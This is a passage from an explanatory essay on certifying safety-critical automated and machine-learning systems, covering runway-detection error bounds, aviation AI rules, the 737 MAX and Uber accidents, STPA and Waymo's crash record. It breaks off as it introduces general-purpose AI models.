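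This bound is tight, but it depends on some optimistic assumptions. Balduzzi and colleagues did not have a million test images, so they took the errors from their much smaller validation set and assumed that a million images would give the same values. Consecutive images are also not independent. If errors stay correlated for 19 frames, a million images are equivalent to about 53,000 independent ones, and ε rises to about 0.13. The calculation also leaves out one runway where the errors had a clear bias, probably because there was too little training data. Leaving it out is acceptable in a demonstration of the mathematics, but a real guarantee would have to cover the runways where the network performs badly.

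A bound on the average error also gives little information about rare, large errors, which are the dangerous ones. If the errors followed the bell curve exactly, the bounds would imply that the extractor misplaces the runway's near end by more than five times its stated uncertainty in about one image in 100 million. But Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors departed from the bell curve mostly at the extremes, so this figure is unreliable.

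More images of the same places would not solve the problem. The network's performance varies so much between runways that, for a claim about unfamiliar ones, the number of runways tested matters more than the number of images. Even if the network had worked perfectly at all 14 airports, and these were a random sample, the result would show with 99 per cent confidence only that it fails at fewer than 28 per cent of airports.

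### AMLAS: building the argument along the way

In 2021 the University of York published a related method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which is not specific to aviation. Its six stages cover the scope of the learned part, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the model and its deployment. Much of the technical work is the same as in the W-shaped process, including testing the learned part within the whole system and verifying the model with data that the developers did not use in training.

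The methods differ mainly in what developers produce. In the W-shaped process, they produce evidence that they have met a list of objectives, whereas in AMLAS they produce a safety case for the learned part, with a template for the argument at each stage. In a safety case for the runway extractor, developers might claim that their images cover every type of runway the aircraft will use. They would have to explain why they believe this, and an assessor could cite the results on unfamiliar runways as evidence against it. The developers would then need to collect more images or restrict the claim to runways in the training data. With a list of objectives, developers are more likely to record that they analysed the data's coverage without saying what the result means for safety.

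AMLAS does not provide a failure probability either. It starts from the system's hazards and safety requirements, so engineers have to establish these by other means. York published SACE, a companion method for the whole system, in 2022.

### The state of the rules

EASA has developed its approach in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA describes its objectives as usable but not definitive, and can already refer to them in individual certification projects. The UK CAA drew on the first concept paper for its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*. Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers more autonomous operations, in which the human user may be at a remote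 location or absent.

EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with a proposal called NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it gives the industry technical guidance in line with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that learns from data, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. At the end of May, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list it, and a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference mentions only the first proposal.

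Werner and colleagues criticize EASA for telling developers what to achieve but giving little guidance on how. They propose a procedure for deriving the learned part's operating conditions from those of the whole system, and they tried it on a collision-avoidance system similar to ACAS Xu. They acknowledge that the procedure meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete assurance case. EASA has sponsored research on practical methods for checking data and testing robustness, and the industry standard should add more detail.

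In the United States, FAA (2024) sets out principles for AI safety that favour working in small steps and using existing regulation as far as possible. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. An FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

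The joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also unfinished. The committee, which received about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot that ended in April 2025, was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, in models that stay fixed in service. The 2025 draft limited use of the standard to level C and below, which SAE International and EUROCAE present as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

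The limit makes the lack of a failure probability less serious. Level C corresponds to a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would take 460,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate with 99 per cent confidence. Anyone is unlikely to fly that many hours before approval, but 1,000 aircraft in service would need only 460 hours each. Under the draft, Daedalean's system could qualify as an adviser to the pilot. For automatic landing, which requires level A, the designers would have to add an independent check and argue that the network itself then needs only level C.

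## Two accidents at the boundaries between parts: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Uber test car

An independent check lets engineers set lower requirements for the part it monitors, but only if the check works when that part goes wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots were the check on MCAS, an automatic function, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In Uber's self-driving test car, the check was an employee in the driver's seat, and the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Boeing and Uber had both made false assumptions about how the parts and the people would affect one another.

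MCAS was conventional software, not AI. The two crashes matter because they test separate validation in avionics, an industry with long experience of it.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. During design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered the upward push by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

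MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor's reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the stabiliser automatically moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but they only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

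On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right. The crew apparently used the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, but the stabiliser was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have reconnected the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

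### Four seconds to react

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic" on the aviation scale of failure effects described earlier. Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, found that this classification did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

The classification rested on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within one second and respond within three more, according to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had asked JATR, a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to review how it had certified the flight controls. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which pilots could easily correct. But a single activation could move it by 2.5 degrees if nobody intervened. That takes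 just over nine seconds, and the first activations on the accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They landed safely, but according to ThePrint, they took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS.

JATR found no studies that supported the four-second figure. It came from instructions for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The three-second part comes from 1968 guidance, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Boeing also had evidence of a slow response. The House Transportation Committee describes a scenario in which a Boeing test pilot took ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a result rated "catastrophic".

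JATR also questioned how Boeing calculated the reliability MCAS needed. For flight outside the normal range, Boeing classified an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which required a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. Because the aircraft would rarely fly in those conditions, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, so the system itself needed to achieve only 10⁻⁴. In JATR's view, the guidance provided that factor for choosing flight tests, not for meeting safety targets.

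### A simulator test without the failed sensor

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would and observed how the pilots responded. They wanted to study this response regardless of what caused the movement, so they did not simulate a false sensor reading. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping.

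The crews on the accident flights had to handle much more. The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right instruments disagreed about airspeed and altitude. The crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, and only the runaway stabiliser checklist dealt with MCAS.

One failed sensor therefore activated MCAS and also made the pilots less likely to stop it. Boeing needed to know how pilots respond when a failed sensor activates MCAS, but its test measured how they respond to a moving stabiliser without the other effects of a sensor failure. A runtime monitor has the same problem if glare can make it fail at the same time as the network it checks.

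Accounts differ on how far the simulated stabiliser moved. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included the maximum movement. But the Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, or 0.81 degrees, and had not considered repeated activations. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes this finding. Neither Boeing's account nor KNKT's describes a test with a false sensor reading.

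### How the design outgrew its analysis

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by just 0.6 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, that takes 2.2 seconds, so the movement would have ended before Boeing expected the pilots to respond. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false activation could now continue well beyond four seconds, which made a quick response by the pilots much more important.

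According to JATR, Boeing's system safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment therefore needed no update. However, the NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the revised function in a simulator and left the hazard classification unchanged.

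A separate analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing had analysed only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Because Boeing already rated this case as catastrophic, it did not revise the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis therefore never covered a single false reading, which is much more likely and which MCAS had made much more dangerous. Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct the stabiliser's position each time.

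Reusing earlier work made these gaps easier to miss. An earlier version of MCAS already flew on a military tanker, so Boeing's engineers did not regard the function as new. The rules for updated aircraft required Boeing to reassess only the changed areas and whatever they affected. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, and JATR found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing also managed its assumptions separately from its requirements, so an engineer who raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees could easily have missed that the change made safety depend more on the four-second assumption.

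The FAA's review of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser as the first three safety issues. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also moves the stabiliser by a small enough amount that pilots can overcome the effect with the control column.

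### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 mph along a road in Tempe, Arizona. It carried Uber's experimental driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data:

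| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
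| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

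The car detected the woman early enough to stop, but its software had difficulty predicting where she was going. The software based its predictions on an object's previous positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along its lane for a vehicle. Unknown objects had no assigned goal, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software treated it as a new object and discarded its previous positions. Because this happened repeatedly, the software could not use the woman's five seconds of steady movement across the road to predict her path.

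The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing there, because its designers had not included that goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her movement, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

### Three ways to brake

Once the software recognised the emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

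Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision, because the software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked immediately within that limit, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and allowed the force to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Better prediction would have made a larger difference. In Uber's own simulation, revised software that kept an object's previous positions and allowed for jaywalking started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

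The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when a British test centre recreated the crash on a closed track, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

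The operator, the only remaining safeguard, was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

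Research cited by the NTSB consistently finds that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had nevertheless cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. The software held back braking partly so that the operator could act, while the operator behaved as if the software needed no supervision. This resembles the circular reasoning described in the first section, in which each of two controllers is safe only if the other is.

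### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who ran the experiment on separately written programs with John Knight, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she points out that you can't tell whether a valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. An engineer can measure how reliably it opens and closes, but even a perfectly reliable valve is dangerous if it opens at the wrong moment.

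An accident can therefore happen even if no component fails. One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which is normal for such legs. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as their designers intended.

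The Uber crash largely fits this description. The car reported no sensor or system failure, and the software suppressed braking as its designers had specified. The operator failed at her task, but Leveson would ask why the system gave a person a task that people are known to do badly. The 737 MAX fits less well because a sensor gave false readings on both flights. But aircraft designers are expected to allow for one failed sensor, so the sensor alone does not explain the crashes.

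### One step of STPA

Leveson's method for finding such hazards is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous situations that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they look for why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe one might have no effect.

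For the Uber car, one command is "brake hard". The third step considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | A collision is unavoidable, and the software does not brake hard to reduce the impact |
| The software gives it when it should not | The software brakes for a hazard that does not exist, and the car behind hits the test car |
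| The software gives it too late | The software waits for one second while the operator is looking away |
| The software stops it too soon | The software reclassifies a pedestrian, predicts a different path and releases the brakes |

The first and third rows describe design choices Uber made. The second describes the danger Uber introduced the delay to avoid. With both dangers in one table, engineers can see that a remedy for one creates the other. They might then require the software to brake as hard as it can for a person in the car's path unless the operator has already taken over.

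The delay also relied on the operator being ready, but the software had no way to check this. A camera recorded the operator's face, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

Such a table is easy to fill in after an accident. STPA gives engineers a systematic set of questions, but it cannot guarantee that they will think of every answer. It also produces no probabilities, so Uber could not have used it to estimate how often the software would misclassify a pedestrian.

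### Could someone have written the assumptions down?

A defender of separate validation can reply that these accidents resulted from bad contracts between parts, since both companies relied on false assumptions. If engineers had written down every assumption and tested the connected parts against it, they would have found the faults without giving up separate validation.

This reply is plausible only if someone could have identified the assumptions before the accidents:

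| Assumption | How the company treated it | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots respond to MCAS within four seconds | Boeing used it in its analysis | Studies had found slower responses |
| Pilots fully correct the stabiliser after each activation | Boeing used it to dismiss repeated activations | A simulator could have tested it |
| Other alerts do not delay the pilots | Boeing's safety assessment did not cover the alerts | Engineers knew which systems used the sensor |
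| Pedestrians cross only at crosswalks | Uber built it into the software | Operators often met jaywalkers and trained for them |
| The software classifies an object consistently | Uber's path prediction depended on it | Recordings of earlier drives could have tested it |
| The operator is watching the road | Uber required it | Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy |

Someone could have written down all six assumptions, and Boeing had explicitly relied on the first two, so the reply is largely right that they could be identified. But stating an assumption did not lead anyone to check it. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond correctly, and Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers but did not design its software to account for them.

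The assumption about the alerts is the hardest to address in the reply. A team responsible for the stabiliser had no obvious reason to think about airspeed warnings. Somebody had to follow one sensor's reading through several systems and into the cockpit to find the connection. A simulator test with a false reading would also have revealed it, but that tests the whole aircraft and its crew. Leveson is right that only someone who looks at the whole system can see this kind of hazard.

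The table also benefits from hindsight, because it contains only assumptions that proved false. Before the accidents, engineers would have had to find them among many true ones. JATR suggests a way to narrow the search, recommending that the FAA check whether each "major" hazard whose main protection is crew action could in fact be catastrophic. For MCAS, this means asking what happens if the pilots do not respond in time, and for the Uber car, what happens if the operator is not watching. Engineers can answer both questions without knowing how likely such lapses are.

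## Driverless car fleets: evidence from the whole system instead of its parts

Engineers can also put the complete car on the road and count its crashes. They do not have to specify what a pedestrian looks like or list every interface, as they would when checking the parts separately, because real streets supply the inputs and a crash is usually easy to recognise. But serious crashes are rare, so engineers can learn little from the count until the cars have driven an enormous distance.

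### The 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the formula used for flight-control software, the distance that the cars must cover without a death, for 95 per cent confidence, is

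n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. With one death the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and with two to 578 million. A car twice as safe as a human driver would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by having none. A car ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

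### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost that far. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
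|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts can be calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals from the counts if the human figures are treated as exact. The intervals therefore account for chance variation but not for errors in the human benchmark.

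The improvement varies greatly with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 7 with pedestrians, while human drivers would have had 404 and 93. Waymo's cars had only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 88 instead of 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo from behind. The count would also include a case like the one in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), in which a car in Dallas struck a man who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

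Deaths are still too rare for a comparison with human drivers. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo therefore includes deaths with serious injuries and does not report them separately. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag are also too rare to compare, with 9 recorded and 13 expected. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too little on them.

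### How Waymo built the benchmark

The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo's researchers included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis used, and made three other choices that affect the result.

The comparison between Waymo and human drivers is based on the number of crashed vehicles instead of the number of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars are in the human data, but when a Waymo and a human driver collide, only one car is in the Waymo data. Counting a collision between two human drivers only once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

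They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Finally, they allowed for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They put these at 32 per cent of the total, which would make the true human rate about 1.47 times the recorded one. This correction rests on a national estimate that may be wrong for a particular city, but the conclusion does not depend on it. The reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent without the correction, instead of 82.

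### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, describes its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers used the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. It had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

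The results varied by city. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes and a longer period. IIHS also included crashes that only damaged property, which are the hardest to compare because people often don't report them.

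Insurance claims data do not depend on crashes being reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. It found that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, which agrees with Waymo's results.

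A common objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. TechSpot notes that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also says that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers, and that crashes at low speed do less harm. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a comparison with people in recent cars, which have better safety equipment. Compared with these drivers, the reductions in insurance claims were still 86 and 90 per cent.

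TechSpot's point about speed is harder to answer. Weighting by district only partly corrects for speed, because a district contains both fast and slow streets.

IIHS complains more generally that companies must report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily but other companies do not, so nobody can work out those companies' crash rates. A change to the federal rules in June 2025 also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, but not equally for all types of crash. Waymo (2025) says this made its total for crashes of any severity impossible to compare with human data, so it dropped that comparison.

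### Past miles and present software

The 271 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software. A strict assessor would count only the miles driven since the last change, because an update can introduce a new fault. Waymo pools all versions, as researchers commonly do in studies of safety equipment such as automatic braking, and says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group.

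The fleet is now large enough to answer part of this objection. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to March, so the cars drove about 50 million in the following three months. If one software version drove all of those miles, Waymo's average rate would give about 34 injury crashes. An update that doubled the rate would produce about 67, far too many to be chance. But the expected number of serious-injury crashes would rise only from 0.6 to 1.1, too small a change to detect. Fleet data can quickly reveal an update that makes the car generally worse, but not one that adds a rare and deadly error.

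Waymo tests each software release against its own criteria and writes a safety case before the cars carry passengers. It uses the crash record later to check whether that process works, not to approve new software. This reasoning resembles the argument for aviation's certification rules and has the same weakness, since the next version may differ in a way that matters.

The cars can also request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. The record measures the cars and the staff together, so a change in staffing could affect it too.

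### A new city

Moving to a new city changes the operational profile, the mix of situations the cars encounter. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates vary much less, from 0.52 to 0.86 across the five areas, which is encouraging for the next city. But none of the five gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

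Early results from a new city are easy to misread because the cars have driven few miles. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars had none, which is good evidence that they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers there.

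### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The recall was a software update, which Waymo said it had finished installing on 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it.

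This fault could not have shown up in the crash statistics, because passing a bus is not a crash. It might have been hard to see there even if children had been hurt. Suppose the cars meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, pass one in ten of them illegally, and hit a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. In 271 million miles, they would illegally pass about 2,700 buses and hit about three children. If all three were badly hurt, Waymo's serious crashes would rise from three to six, and its reduction in such crashes would fall from 95 to 90 per cent, which would still look excellent even though the cars had a known fault that could kill children.

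In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. The department said that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, the whole fleet. Waymo called the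 recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said that the closed-lane problem, for which it was still working on a remedy, had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so its 271 million miles of good results had no bearing on the closed lanes. Someone had to look at individual incidents, work out which rule the car had broken, and search for other situations where it would break the same rule.

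### From modules to one trained network

Fleet evidence matters more as driving software becomes harder to divide. The traditional design, which Uber's test car used, has three main modules. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and classes. Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path for the car.

Separating perception from planning loses information. If perception passes on only "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, standing still", the planner cannot take into account that the person is looking at a phone and leaning towards the road. In an end-to-end system, developers train the stages together, from the sensor data to the planned path. The stages exchange long lists of numbers instead of a short list of objects, and training adjusts all the stages to improve the driving. Recorded human driving supplies many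 of the right answers, so developers need fewer hand-made labels.

It is harder to say how much better the cars drive as a result. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), Hu and colleagues trained all the stages together, and their system planned better paths than earlier systems on recorded drives. Zhai and colleagues then showed that a small network given the car's recent movement but no images could score about as well on a standard measure of how closely a plan matches the human driver's path, because continuing as before is a good plan on most recorded drives. As with ACAS Xu, only a closed-loop test can show whether the car drives safely.

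Engineers can validate modules separately if they can specify what each one must provide to the next. For example, they can require perception to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest half metre, then check the planner on the assumption that it does. They can't write such a requirement when the stages of a system trained as a whole pass each other lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. If the developers retrain that system to handle school buses, every stage may change, and they have to test all of its driving again.

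Developers have three main ways to recover some of what they lose. One is to train the network to produce intermediate outputs, such as objects and lanes, alongside the path. Testers can compare these outputs with labelled scenes to help locate faults. But the planner may not use them, so a network could correctly report a stop arm and still drive past the bus because the path depends on other values inside the network. Testers can check for this by changing the internal signal for the stop arm and seeing whether the path changes.

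Simulation tests the complete system before release. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This gives some evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen, but the simulated road users must behave realistically, and the simulation cannot cover situations that nobody thought to include.

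The third method is an independent checking layer, a separate program that rejects a path if it would hit something, leave the road or break a traffic rule. In December 2025, Waymo described a design that combines such a check on each planned path with end-to-end training and readable intermediate outputs. Engineers can write a contract for the checker, which they cannot do for the network. But a checker that takes its list of objects from the same network will miss whatever the network misses, just as glare could blind both TaxiNet and its monitor. Stopping is also a less reliable fallback for a car than for a taxiing aircraft, because a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

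### Why this works better for cars

Matching the safety of human drivers is a moderate target. Their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per three million hours of driving, at an average of 30 mph. The target for an airliner's flight-control software is over 300 times stricter. At the same average speed and their present 200 million miles a year, Waymo's cars would have to drive for more than 400 years without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that they met the airliner target.

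A car fleet also produces useful evidence long before there is enough data to estimate its death rate, because non-fatal crashes are much more common than fatal ones. A reactor's protection system is needed far less often. Even with 400 identical reactors, each having one real demand per year, it would take 75,000 years to demonstrate Sizewell B's target at the same confidence.

The first cars still have to go on the road before the fleet has a driving record. A company can start with a few cars on slow streets and expand as the evidence grows, and if it has misjudged the software, the first crash will probably involve only a handful of people. An airline cannot limit the harm this way, because even the first passenger flight may carry 200 people.

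## General-purpose AI models: when the component has no fixed function and may recognise a test

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It has no particular job, unlike driving software, which has one job even when developers train it as a single network. The same language model can translate a letter, write a program or describe a photograph. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser. A conventional program carries out each action the model proposes and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next one.

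Suppose an airline gives its mechanics a general-purpose AI model that reads defect reports, photographs and manuals and recommends repairs. Mechanics might ask it how to replace a seat belt or whether a crack can wait until next week. Nobody knows how often each kind of question will come up, so testers have no operational profile. They often have no test oracle either, because two experts may disagree about whether an answer is right. Without a bounded task, engineers also can't write the half of the model's contract that states what it guarantees.

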